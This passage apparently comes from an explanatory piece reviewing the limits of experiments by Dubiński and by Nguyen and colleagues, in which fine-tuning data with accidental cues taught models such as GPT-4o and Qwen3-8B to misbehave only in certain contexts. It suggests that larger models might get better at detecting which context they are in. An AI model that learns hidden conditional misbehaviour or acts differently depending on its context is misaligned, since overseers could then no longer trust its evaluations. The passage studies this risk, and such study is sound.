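Researchers in these experiments know what data they added, but not everything the models had learned before. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 without access to OpenAI's original training data. Nguyen and colleagues used base models, but one of them, Qwen3-8B, had apparently learned some caution in pretraining. Before any safety training, it gave unsafe answers to 33.3% of the 420 harmful prompts, compared with 72.1% for Gemma.

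Most of the other models had fewer than 15 billion parameters, and none of the experiments reproduces a leading developer's full training sequence. Larger models might learn more general rules from the same data or get better at detecting which context they are in. These experiments can't show which effect would be stronger.

The data are also much simpler than a developer's. In the recipe experiment, fish predicted poison perfectly, but bad examples in real training data would be rarer and harder to recognise from their context. That could make a conditional rule harder to learn, and it would make the rule harder to find because nobody would know which cue to test. Dubiński and colleagues point out that real training data come from many teams and suppliers, each with its own format, so accidental cues are likely. They didn't test reinforcement learning, and they leave open how often such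 cues would lead to conditional misbehaviour in a production model.
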